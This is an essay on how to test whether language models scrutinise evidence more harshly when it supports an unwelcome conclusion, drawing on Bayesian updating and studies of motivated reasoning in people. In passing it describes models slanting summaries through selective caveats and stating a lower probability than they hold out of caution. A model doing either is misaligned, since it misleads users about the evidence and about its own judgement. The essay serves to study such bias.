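# Testing whether language models scrutinize evidence asymmetrically depending on which conclusion it supports

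## What asymmetric scrutiny means

Asymmetric scrutiny means holding evidence to a stricter or looser standard because of the conclusion it supports. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to review a study of a wage subsidy. The study followed 2,000 jobseekers for a year, with a lottery deciding who got the subsidy, and found that employment was six percentage points higher among those who got it. In a new conversation, the researcher submits the same text, except that employment is now six points lower. The model lists two flaws in the first version and six in the second. One of the six is that a year is too short a follow-up, which the model didn't mention in the first version even though the follow-up was the same length.

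The two texts are a matched pair, meaning two versions of the same evidence that differ only in the conclusion they support. A version's direction is the conclusion it supports. Both versions have the same sample, method and effect size, so the quality of the study can't explain the four extra flaws. Chance might explain them, and so might prior knowledge, since a reader who knows a lot about wage subsidies can have good reason to find one of the results more suspicious. If neither explains them, the model has used two standards. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, similarly describe partisan bias in people as holding political opponents to harsher standards than others for similar or identical conduct, and note that this is commonly called hypocrisy.

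People already use models for this sort of judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 graded papers on microbes and cancer much as domain experts did, though the smaller GPT-5 Nano sometimes misread methodological terms and gave papers lower grades as a result. A model that matches experts on average could still grade papers more harshly when they report one kind of result, and comparing its grades with the experts' wouldn't reveal this if the experts share the bias.

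*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) asked models pairs of patient questions that differed in framing and checked whether both answers implied the same treatment effect. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) built puzzles about conflicting laboratory reports, in which one answer satisfied more of the reported findings and another satisfied fewer but fitted the expected biology. When given only the logical constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported answer 90% and 96% of the time, respectively. When the same constraints were written as scientific prose, Claude Opus 5 often chose the answer that fitted the expected biology.

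Asymmetric scrutiny is probably hardest to notice in politics. If someone asks whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, a model might summarise ten studies and attach caveats only to those that support one side. The summary can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true.

### Four things that can differ

A tester can look for the asymmetry in four places: the quality rating the model gives the evidence, the flaws it alleges, the effort it puts into checking (words of reasoning, searches, recalculated statistics), and the size of its update, meaning how much its stated probability changes after it sees the evidence.

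A model can show one of these asymmetries without the others. One model might allege six flaws in the harmful-subsidy version and two in the other, yet rate both studies 7 out of 10 and shift its opinion equally far for each. Another might write two reviews of equal length with the same flaws and ratings, then shift its opinion a long way on the first version and hardly at all on the second. The second model is arguably worse, though it would seem fair to anyone who read only its reviews. Extra effort is harder to judge because checking is good, but if both versions contain the same arithmetic error and the model recalculates only one, it will find the error only there.

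In people, the four tend to occur together, though not always. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, measured the first three separately. They gave 54 students fourteen short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, and told them to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise. On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments on those five issues and produced more refutations when asked to list their thoughts. The total number of thoughts rose significantly on only three issues. None of these effects appeared on the other two issues, executing minors and blood alcohol checks.

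Edwards and Smith could give all their students the same fourteen arguments because the students disagreed with each other, so an argument that was unwelcome to some was welcome to others. Someone testing a single model has no second group with the opposite view, so they use a matched pair, which gives the same model two versions of the evidence that support opposite conclusions.

### The capital punishment experiment

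Nearly all of this work goes back to Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. The three psychologists suspected that people with strong opinions take "confirming" evidence at face value and criticise the "disconfirming" kind, so that a mixed body of evidence would drive opposed camps further apart. (Why people would do this is a separate dispute, in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion, the subject of Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, is one candidate.)

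The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half of them for it and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so that neither method was always paired with the same conclusion.

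*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. Students first saw a card with only the result of a study and rated, from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their views. A second card described the method and the criticisms of it. The students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining their ratings, and again rated the change in their views. They then repeated the sequence with the other study.

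| Mean score, from −8 to 8 | Proponents (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding against it | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding against it | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty, after both | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters, after both | 1.4 | −1.8 |

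Each camp rated the study that agreed with it two or three points higher than the other. The opponents didn't think much of the study on their own side, but they thought much less of the other. After reading the same two studies, the camps reported that their views had moved in opposite directions.

The two groups split only after they read the card with the method and criticisms. After the result card alone, both reported moving the way the result pointed. The study finding deterrence raised support for the death penalty by 1.3 among proponents and 0.4 among opponents. After reading the method and criticisms, opponents reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 against the death penalty. People seem to have needed details to criticize before they could discount a result, and a model reviewing a full paper always has such details.

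Two complaints followed, and they count much more against the last two rows of the table than the first four. One is that self-reported change is a weak measure. Someone who has just written an essay criticizing a study may report having moved away from its conclusion when their attitude hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people how far they had changed, but found none when they measured attitudes before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization is real but infrequent.

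The other complaint is that the 1979 study had no comparison group, since every student saw mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock reran the experiment online. Among the 118 people who saw one study on each side, the ratings nearly matched those from 1979. Proponents rated the quality of the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents 2.8 points higher. But these people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned 686 participants to six combinations of studies, which could favour deterrence, contradict it or be inconclusive. Both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. Belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale, in each camp, among people who saw two favourable studies than among those who saw two contrary ones. The difference in support for the death penalty itself was smaller, at 0.68 points among proponents and,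 with the correction in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 0.23 among opponents.

The evidence for unequal ratings is strong, but most of the evidence for polarization is weak. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, attributes the confusion to the word "reject", which writers use when people dislike a piece of evidence, wrongly implying that it didn't change their opinions. When testing a model, it is therefore better to measure its opinion with and without the evidence than to ask how far the evidence changed its mind. This is easy with models because a tester can start each conversation from an identical state, which a psychologist can't do with a student.

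### Measuring an update

To say whether two updates are equally large, one needs a scale, and percentages turn out to be a bad one.

A reader's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the new study, say 80% for the claim that the wage subsidy raises employment rather than lowers it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If studies like this one report a gain 60% of the time when the subsidy helps and 20% of the time when it hurts, a reported gain has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3. If they report a loss 20% of the time when it helps and 60% of the time when it hurts, a reported loss has a ratio of 1/3.

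Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest when written in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A prior of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. A reported gain triples those odds to 12 to 1, or 92%, while a reported loss divides them by three to 4 to 3, or 57%. A perfectly fair reader therefore goes up 12 points after a reported gain and down 23 after a reported loss.

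Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of the claim start at 1.39 (natural logarithms), and the two versions move them up or down by the same 1.10. On this scale, equally strong evidence for and against the claim moves belief by equal amounts. Equal changes in percentage points can hide unequal treatment. A model that goes from 80% up to 92% and from 80% down to 68% has moved 12 points each way, but it has multiplied the odds by nearly 3 for the supporting evidence and divided them by less than 2 for the opposing evidence.

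The same problem may affect the capital punishment data. Guess and Coppock estimate that each contrary study moved proponents' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points and each favourable one by only 0.12, while opponents moved more in response to studies that supported deterrence. Taken at face value, both camps responded more to evidence against their view. But people near the end of a seven-point scale have little room to move further towards it, which could also produce this pattern. The estimates are too rough to say which explanation is more likely.

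*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured changes in models' log-odds in decibans. Evidence is worth ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 3 is 4.8 decibans. On average, every model's log-odds rose after supporting results and fell after refuting ones, but the size of these changes varied widely between models. The supporting and refuting results came from different experiments (one drug that raises a gene's activity, another that lowers it), so a stronger response to one kind of result would not by itself be asymmetric scrutiny.

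Calibration is different from even-handed scrutiny. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires knowing which claims are true, and a good overall score can hide a slant. Suppose a model gives 70% to a hundred claims, half of them welcome to a political party and half unwelcome. If 60% of the welcome claims and 80% of the unwelcome ones are true, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probabilities are 10 points too high for the welcome claims and 10 points too low for the unwelcome ones. Both errors favor the party.

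### What a model's "belief" is

All this assumes that a model has a probability to update. A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then train further to give useful answers. Given some text, it produces a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

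Testers can mostly set aside whether a language model believes anything, provided they say which behaviour they are using as a stand-in for belief. They can ask the model for a probability ("how likely is it that the subsidy raises employment?"), compare the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "true" and "false", or make it choose between two conclusions. The choice is the crudest measure, because a model that has dropped from 90% to 60% still picks the same side. Token probabilities are finer but awkward to use with models that reason at length before answering, because by then the answer depends on which line of reasoning the model happened to sample.

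The stand-ins can also differ from the network's internal processing. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the network's internal activity carries information about how strong a piece of clinical evidence is, while the model's stated grades do not. Stated grades are therefore weak evidence of whether the model's internal processing is even-handed. Still, the stated answer is what helps or harms most users.

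Language models sample tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers, and one pair of reviews proves little. Suppose the number of flaws a model lists varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between two single reviews then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a gap of two flaws is consistent with noise. With fifty reviews of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.3, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to noise.

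Some testers remove the randomness instead. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed three models every item twice, with and without a possible trigger for a bias, and defined the bias as the difference between the paired answers. It set the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero, so that the models took the most probable token each time. This makes a result easier to reproduce, but it still gives one answer to one wording, and a trivial rewording might have changed that answer. A test at temperature zero therefore needs many wordings, while a test with random draws needs many runs and preferably many wordings too.

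## When a rational reader may judge opposed studies differently

Suppose a model rates the wage-subsidy study 8 out of 10 when the subsidy raises employment and 4 out of 10 when it lowers employment. Enough repeated runs will settle whether the ratings differ, but a difference doesn't by itself show that the model is biased. The two texts describe the same method, but they may not deserve equal ratings, because a study's result is itself some evidence about how well the researchers carried that method out.

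People often reason this way about instruments. If one kitchen scale reads 1.01 kg for a one-kilogram bag of flour and another of the same make reads 3 kg, we can tell that the second is probably broken without opening it. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) gives the example of a manager who hears from a dozen co-workers that an employee is doing a bad job, and then from one more that he is very capable. The manager had no prior reason to trust the last co-worker less than the others, but that co-worker is still far more likely to be a poor judge, or to have seen an uncharacteristic performance, than the other twelve are to be wrong.

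### How a result bears on reliability

Let H be the claim that the subsidy raises employment, and suppose the reader's prior for H is 90%. Having read the method but not the result, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the study is reliable. The other 30% covers flaws the paper might not reveal, such as a coding error or a botched lottery. Reliable studies give the right answer 95% of the time, and unreliable ones 50% of the time.

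Counting cases is the easiest way to work this out. H is true in 9,000 of 10,000 situations like this one, and the studies come out as follows.

| | For H, reliable | For H, unreliable | Against H, reliable | Against H, unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true (9,000) | 5,985 | 1,350 | 315 | 1,350 |
| H false (1,000) | 35 | 150 | 665 | 150 |

Results support H in 7,520 studies, of which 6,020 (80%) are reliable. Results go against H in 2,480 studies, of which only 980 (40%) are reliable. So a reader who thought equally well of both versions of a study before seeing the result should, without any bias, now think the version that supports H is about twice as likely to be reliable.

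The two results are nevertheless equally strong evidence. The study supports H in 7,335 of the 9,000 cases where H is true (81.5%) and in 185 of the 1,000 cases where it is false (18.5%). A result for H therefore has a likelihood ratio of 81.5/18.5, or 4.4. A result against H has the same ratio in the other direction, because it occurs in 81.5% of cases where H is false and 18.5% of cases where H is true. The reader's log-odds should rise or fall by the same 1.48, which takes the probability of H from 90% up to 97.5% or down to 67%.

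The prior plays no part in the 4.4, because each percentage comes from a single row of the table. If H were true in 5,000 cases instead of 9,000, the rows would change size but the percentages within them wouldn't. The reliability figures mix the two rows, so they do depend on the prior:

| Prior for H | Chance the study is reliable, after a result for H / against H | Likelihood ratio, either way | Probability of H, after a result for H / against H |
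|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% / 70% | 4.4 | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| 90% | 80% / 40% | 4.4 | 97.5% / 67% |
| 99% | 81% / 22% | 4.4 | 99.8% / 96% |

On these assumptions, stronger beliefs should produce wider gaps in ratings even among perfectly fair readers. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes two experiments in which Koehler (1993) found something like this in people. In the first, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then had them rate studies of low or high quality. They rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong. Participants had no stake in the fictitious issues, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. The second experiment used professionals on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, and the effect was larger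 among the sceptics than among the parapsychologists. That would make sense if the sceptics were more certain, though it doesn't show that their ratings differed by the right amount.

The gap also depends on how unsure the reader is about the study's reliability. If the paper were detailed enough to make the reader 95% sure that the study was reliable, the ratings after the result would be 97% and 84%, a much smaller gap. Some flaws are also visible in the text, such as the wage-subsidy study's one-year follow-up, which is the same in both versions. An unwelcome result can be a reason to suspect an unreported coding error, but it doesn't change the length of the follow-up.

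The wording of a rating question matters a lot because, as Gerber and Green point out, people call evidence "unconvincing" either when the method is poor or when the conclusion seems false. A fair model may well give different answers for the two halves of a matched pair if asked how convincing each study is, but it should give the same answer for both if asked whether the sample was large enough.

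### Counting the prior twice

The usual mistake is to use the lowered reliability estimate to discount the same result that lowered it. The reader sees the study against H, concludes that it has only a 40% chance of being reliable, and then uses that 40% to decide how much the result should count. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 against H instead of 4.4. After a result for H, the same procedure uses 80% and gives a ratio of about 6.2 in favour of H. The reader has now counted the prior twice, once as the starting point and again through the judgement about the study's method.

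A reader may use the new 40% probability that the study against H is reliable to average two conclusions. If the study is reliable, the probability of H is 315/980, or 32%. If it is unreliable, its result is uninformative and the probability of H stays at 90%. Averaging these with weights of 40% and 60% gives 67%, the same answer as before. But the reader may not put the 40% back into the calculation of how strong the evidence was.

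Starting from 90%, a reader who counts the prior twice ends up at 98% after the result for H and 81% after the result against it. In percentage points, these moves of 8 and 9 look more even-handed than those of a fair reader, who moves 7.5 up and 23 down. In log-odds, however, the biased reader moves 1.82 up and 0.74 down, while the fair reader moves 1.48 each way.

Double counting can also produce polarization. If this reader sees one study on each side and judges both from their starting opinion, their belief rises from 90% to 96%. Someone who starts at 10% and makes the same mistake falls to 4%. Two fair readers would end at the 90% and 10% they started with. Lord, Ross and Lepper seem to have recognized this problem in 1979. According to MacCoun, they thought their students' main failing was using the evaluated evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified the biased evaluation,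 rather than the biased evaluation itself.

They were more permissive about the evaluation itself. They wrote that there could be no real quarrel with inferring that studies which fit one's expectations are "more probative than, or methodologically superior to" those which don't. On the assumptions above, a reader may infer that such studies have superior methods, but not that they are more probative. Kelly's 2008 philosophy paper, *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, rejects the view that readers may give less weight to contrary evidence as long as their original belief was justified, because this makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree, and a reader first consults the one whose office is nearer. If the first testimony gives the reader grounds to discount the second, the reader's final belief depends on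 which office was nearer.

The same thing happens in the worked example, where a reader who double counts starts at 50%, sees the study for H first and goes up to 81.5%. They then think the opposing study has only a 50% chance of being reliable, give it a likelihood ratio of 2.7 instead of 4.4, and finish at 62%. With the studies in the other order, they finish at 38%. A fair reader finishes at 50% both times. An easy check on a language model would therefore be to give it the same two studies in both orders, although some models might favour whatever they read last for reasons unrelated to belief.

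### Moving towards an unconvincing study

A fair reader can call a study unconvincing, then, but can't use that as a reason to stay put. Gerber and Green prove this for beliefs about quantities, using a standard formula for combining a prior estimate with a new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Here σ₀² is the variance of the reader's prior, a measure of how unsure they were, and σ₁² is the variance of the study's error. Suppose the reader expects the subsidy to raise employment by 4 points and both standard deviations are 2 points, so that the fraction is one half. A study finding a gain of 6 would move the estimate to 5. A study finding a loss of 6 would instead move it to −1. The reader would then see only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the true effect is as bad as the second study found, so by Gerber and Green's definition that study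 is extremely unconvincing. Yet it moved the estimate by 5 points, compared with 1 point for the convincing study.

The formula assumes that the reader knows how large the study's error is likely to be. If they don't, a very surprising result may suggest that the error is larger than reported, and the reader's estimate should move less than the formula gives. It should still normally move toward the result.

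For this reason Gerber and Green think that only changes in belief, not ratings of evidence, offer a compelling test of whether people depart from Bayes' rule. Their own test used Gallup polls on approval of US presidents from 1953 to 1988. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about every president, but that could reflect what they wanted from a president rather than how they handled news. Yearly changes in approval are better evidence of how they handled news. Measured in log-odds, the two parties' changes had a correlation of 0.79. Gerber and Green also compared each party with independents, to see whether partisans responded less when the news was bad for their side, and found differences too small to distinguish from zero. Yearly averages could hide bias that fades within weeks, as they acknowledge, and 29 yearly changes isn't many. Still, these data are hard to reconcile with the idea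 that partisans ignore bad news.

### When the two directions really do differ

The equal ratios of 4.4 depend on the assumptions that studies make mistakes equally often in both directions and that a study's chance of being reliable is the same whether or not H is true. If either assumption is false, a fair reader may respond more strongly to one result than to the other.

First, suppose that unreliable studies find a benefit 80% of the time, rather than half the time, whether or not there is one, because researchers who cut corners usually hope to report a success. A result for H then has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favor of H, while a result against H has a ratio of 7.6 against it. A fair reader should therefore give more weight to the finding of no benefit, even if they were sure the subsidy worked.

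For the other assumption, let H be the claim that telepathy exists. If it doesn't, competent researchers may get bored and leave the field to careless ones. Say studies are reliable 90% of the time if telepathy is real and 50% of the time if it isn't, and unreliable studies are again equally likely to give either result. The ratios happen to match those in the previous example, 3.3 for telepathy and 7.6 against. In both examples, the difference comes from beliefs about how studies go wrong, which a reader could have written down before seeing any result.

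Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that beliefs of this kind can even lead two rational people to disagree more after reading the same evidence. In one example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the expert consensus agrees with her. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't deter murder, and also thinks there is only a 20% chance that the consensus agrees with him. Both assume that studies point to the truth 90% of the time when the consensus is right, and that when it is wrong, researcher bias makes studies equally likely to point either way. After they read one study on each side, Bayes' rule raises Alice's confidence in deterrence from 80% to 88% and lowers Bob's from 20% to 12%.

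Alice isn't double counting, because she expects contrary studies to be fairly common even if she is right (42% of studies) and supporting ones to be rare if she is wrong (18%). So for her, a supporting study has a ratio of 3.2 and a contrary one has a ratio of only about 2. Jern and colleagues prove that such opposed updating requires some background factor that affects the evidence by a route other than the truth of the claim. It isn't extremely rare when there is such a factor. When they drew the probabilities at random for three arrangements of this kind, the two people moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* reports that ideally rational agents can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

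But the example works only if both people think they are in the minority. If Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the experts agree with her, the ratios swap. Contrary studies then move her more than supporting ones, and one study on each side takes her from 80% to 69%. A language model has been trained on a great deal of expert writing and probably shares the experts' view on most questions where they have one. On these numbers, it should respond more to evidence against its opinion than to evidence for it.

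Rational readers may also judge opposed studies differently when the claim being tested is vague. In a second model of the same experiment, Jern and colleagues suppose that people think of deterrence as a scale from very weak to very strong, and call the death penalty "effective" if it falls in the upper half. Someone who thinks the effect is probably very strong and someone who thinks it is probably moderate would expect different study results if the penalty is effective, so they can disagree about how strongly a given study supports the claim that it is. A tester can avoid most of this disagreement by asking about a precise claim, such as whether employment rose by more than two points.

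MacCoun adds another defensible asymmetry, in decisions rather than beliefs. Suppose a regulator has to declare a drug safe or unsafe, and considers wrongly calling it safe nine times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. The threshold that minimizes expected regret is the regret from a false positive divided by the sum of the regrets from both errors. The regulator should therefore declare the drug safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, and can reasonably demand more evidence of safety than of danger. But MacCoun notes that this threshold can't justify treating the same data as weaker evidence because of the side it supports. A model that puts the probability of safety at 85% may just be applying such a threshold when it declines to call the drug safe, but it misstates its belief if it reports 70% out of caution.

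An unequal rating is weak evidence of motive, because there are so many legitimate reasons to treat studies unequally. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students in the death penalty experiment reasoned like Alice and Bob, only that the data can't rule it out. Hahn and Harris (2014) similarly complained that psychologists who study motivated reasoning are often too quick to call people biased without showing how they depart from a rational standard. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, cites Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) on how hard it is to tell wishful thinking from reasoning that only looks odd. This is hard largely because people tend to believe the conclusions they like, so an experiment that varies how welcome a result is usually also varies how surprising it is.

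Jettinghoff nevertheless thinks the rational explanation is incomplete. It covers people who doubt good evidence against their view, but in four of Jettinghoff's studies people also treated poor information, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it favoured what they preferred to believe. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a fair reader would also rate welcome information somewhat higher. In the worked example, a welcome result raises a study's rating from 70% to 80%. The better argument is that anyone can recognize an anecdote, whatever it concludes. The conclusion might make the anecdote more believable, but it doesn't change what kind of evidence it is. To separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already believing it, an experimenter needs a design that neutralizes the prior.

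### Looking harder for flaws in unwelcome studies

The discussion so far has assumed that readers put the same effort into every study. In practice, people read unwelcome studies more closely, and Kelly defends this in the most interesting part of his paper.

Kelly contrasts two ways in which Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogues, might reject an argument that the soul is immortal. In the first, Cebes dogmatically reasons that the argument must have a flaw because its conclusion is false, and he doesn't look for the flaw. In the second, he suspects a flaw for the same reason, but he looks for it and finds a real equivocation that he would otherwise have missed. His prior belief led him to the equivocation, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation itself. That is a good objection, and it would be no better if it came from someone who liked the conclusion.

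On Kelly's view, how closely to examine evidence is a practical question that might depend on things like whether one has a plane to catch, but one's confidence afterwards should depend only on the evidence one has. Scientists spend far more effort on anomalies than on observations their theories already explain, and few people think this is a mistake.

The worked example supports Kelly here. Suppose the reader has time to check only one of the two studies thoroughly enough to learn whether it is reliable. Checking the study that supports H would move their confidence in H from 97.5% to either 90% or 99.4%. Checking the study that opposes H would move it from 67% to either 90% or 32%. A reader with limited time should therefore check the study that opposes H, because the result would change their confidence much more.

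Uneven scrutiny can later skew a reader's view of the evidence, even when every flaw they find is real. Suppose 40 of 100 welcome studies and 40 of 100 unwelcome ones have a serious flaw. The reader skims the welcome studies and catches one flaw in five, but reads the unwelcome ones closely and catches four in five. The studies that still seem sound then favour the reader's side by 92 to 68, although the literature was evenly balanced.

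A reader can correct for this by remembering how closely they read each study. Of the 92 welcome studies that survived, 32 (35%) are still flawed, compared with 8 of the 68 unwelcome ones (12%). That leaves 60 sound studies on each side. An unwelcome study that has survived a close reading therefore deserves more trust than a welcome one that has survived a skim, though probably very few people treat it that way.

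An experiment described by MacCoun shows the same mechanism with a real error. Mahoney (1977) sent behaviour-modification experts a manuscript whose method was always the same but whose results varied. The manuscript accidentally contained a typing mistake of some technical importance, and reviewers whose version had unwelcome results were significantly more likely to notice it. They were right about the mistake, but an editor who compared their reviews with the others would have wrongly concluded that their version had more flaws.

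Kelly accepts much of this. People who don't know that they search selectively can reasonably believe what their evidence supports, just as someone who hears only bad things about a man can reasonably dislike him if they have no idea that their informant is holding back the good things. But once people know that they search selectively, they have to adjust for it. Kelly concludes that people who know about belief polarization should be less confident in beliefs it has probably strengthened, unless they have some special reason to think they are an exception.

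It is harder to say how much less confident the reader should be. A reader might be able to estimate how many flaws they miss when skimming, but Kelly describes another effect of close reading that is harder to correct for. People who dislike a result also think up alternative explanations for it. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter credits the death penalty, while an opponent wonders whether policing, incomes or the age of the population explains the difference. A good alternative explanation does weaken the evidence. But the supporter can't easily allow for alternatives they never thought of, and the only remedy may be to look for some.

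*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, observes that Kelly makes selective scrutiny look rational by comparing it with dogmatism, which is an easy standard to beat. The more demanding comparison is with a reader who scrutinizes both sides equally, and in that comparison Kelly's case depends on the reader having limited time.

For a language model, time often isn't short. A second careful reading costs very little, and the model may be reviewing only one of the two studies in any given conversation, so it isn't choosing between them. There is also a problem that Kelly's solitary reader doesn't have. Someone who receives a review listing six flaws will take that as information about the study. They don't know how hard the model looked, or that it would have found two flaws if the result had gone the other way, so they can't correct for it. Extra scrutiny of a surprising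 result seems fine to me*—*

a solitary inquirer might say, and be right. A reviewer has to check both versions equally closely, or else tell the user how closely it looked.

### Even-handed updating in three conditions

A definition of even-handedness has to allow the reasonable differences in judgment and exclude the rest. We can define calibrated, even-handed updating by three conditions, but not by equal ratings or equal changes in percentage points.

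On a matched pair, starting from the same prior, the model's log-odds for H should rise after the result for H by as much as they fall after the result against it. If the model has reasons to expect more errors in one direction, the two changes should differ by the amount those reasons imply. A tester can ask in advance how often a study like this would find a gain if the subsidy works, and how often if it doesn't. The answers fix both likelihood ratios before the model is shown the result.

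A model should update more on better evidence and not at all on worthless evidence. In the worked example, a study with a 95% chance of being reliable has a likelihood ratio of 12.8. The ratio falls to 4.4 at 70%, 1.7 at 30%, and 1 at 0%, where the study leaves belief unchanged.

The probabilities that the model states after reading the evidence should match how often the claims turn out to be true. This should hold separately for the claims it favours and for those it doesn't.

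Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested some related requirements on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both became more confident when given evidence for the correct answer, and their stated confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger, such as when it came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post. The higher confidence didn't always come with higher accuracy. Irrelevant passages should not have affected confidence, but they lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. Evidence against the correct answer significantly lowered confidence only in GPT-4o. These results don't test symmetry, because the supporting and conflicting passages weren't matched in strength.

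Each condition is easy to satisfy on its own. A model that ignores all evidence passes the symmetry test, since its confidence stays the same whichever side a study supports, but it fails on responsiveness. The table compares this model with three other readers of the worked example, all starting from 90%.

| Reader | Probability of H, after a result for H / against H | Change in log-odds, up / down | Fails |
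|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 97.5% / 67% | 1.48 / 1.48 | none |
| Ignores all evidence | 90% / 90% | 0 / 0 | responsiveness |
| Counts the prior twice | 98% / 81% | 1.82 / 0.74 | symmetry, calibration |
| Overreacts twofold | 99.4% / 32% | 2.97 / 2.97 | calibration |

The reader who ignores all the evidence is also calibrated, because it gives H 90% every time and H is true 90% of the time in this example. But its answers are unhelpful in the same way as a forecast that always gives the average chance of rain, which is no use for deciding whether to take an umbrella. The reader who overreacts treats both sides alike and responds more to better studies, but when it gives H 32%, H is true 67% of the time. Detecting this error requires knowing the outcomes, which nobody yet knows for many of the questions on which people most suspect bias.

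## How to reverse a conclusion while holding the evidence fixed

Checking these conditions requires two texts that differ only in the direction of the evidence. Such pairs are hard to write because changing "higher" to "lower" in an abstract can also make it gloomier and more surprising, and sometimes makes it inconsistent with its other numbers. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, mostly in experiments on people.

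### Swapping the labels on a table

The neatest reversal leaves every number where it is and moves the headings. Kahan and colleagues (2017) did this in their experiment on "motivated numeracy". As *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes it, people saw a table with two rows and two columns from a fictional study, either of a skin cream or of a gun control measure. A superficial reading suggested one conclusion and the correct calculation supported the other. Here is an invented table of that kind:

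| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 225 | 75 |
| Cities that didn't | 100 | 20 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 83% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did worse. A hasty reader who sees only that 225 is the largest number concludes that the ban works. If the experimenter swaps the two column headings, the cities with a ban did better, and the arithmetic is just as hard.

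Kahan and colleagues found that people interpreted the gun control table correctly more often when the correct answer suited their politics, and that this gap was widest among people who were good with numbers. Replications have had mixed results, especially for the second finding. Even the first finding may not reflect bias, since a surprising answer is a reason to check the calculation.

Dash and colleagues (2025) gave language models a gun control problem of this kind, mostly after telling them to adopt a political persona, so their main result is about role-play. With a current model and no persona, the task is probably too easy. If the model divides 225 by 300 correctly every time, its accuracy won't differ between conclusions, so a tester would have to compare something else, such as the caveats it adds to each answer.

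### Labels that carry information

Comparing the two gun control tables is cleaner than comparing gun control with skin cream, because readers know different things about guns and skin cream. The Election Truth Alliance (2026) ran into this problem in a larger test, of 45 models from 19 vendors, which it reported in October 2026 in *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict*. The Alliance is an advocacy group that argues that the 2024 US election results contain unexplained anomalies.

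The models interpreted three charts of precinct-level results from Georgia's 2024 presidential vote, including a heat map of turnout against vote share. One set of charts named the election, and the other did not identify the place or the contest. Most models reached different conclusions about the two sets. They often called the pattern suspicious when the election was unnamed, but tended to attribute it to ordinary politics or demographics when the charts named the election.

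The group defines bias as a consistent change in how a model treats equivalent content when only a real-world identifier differs. By that definition the models are biased, but so is any reader who knows something about US elections. Suppose the pattern in the charts is ten times as likely under large-scale interference as under ordinary politics. A reader who knows only that the charts show an election somewhere might start with a 10% chance of interference and should end at 53%. A reader who knows it was Georgia in 2024 might start at 0.5% and should end at 5%. The verdict flips although both readers gave the charts the same weight. The label could also change that weight, since someone who knows how Georgia's cities and rural counties vote would expect some clustering even without interference.

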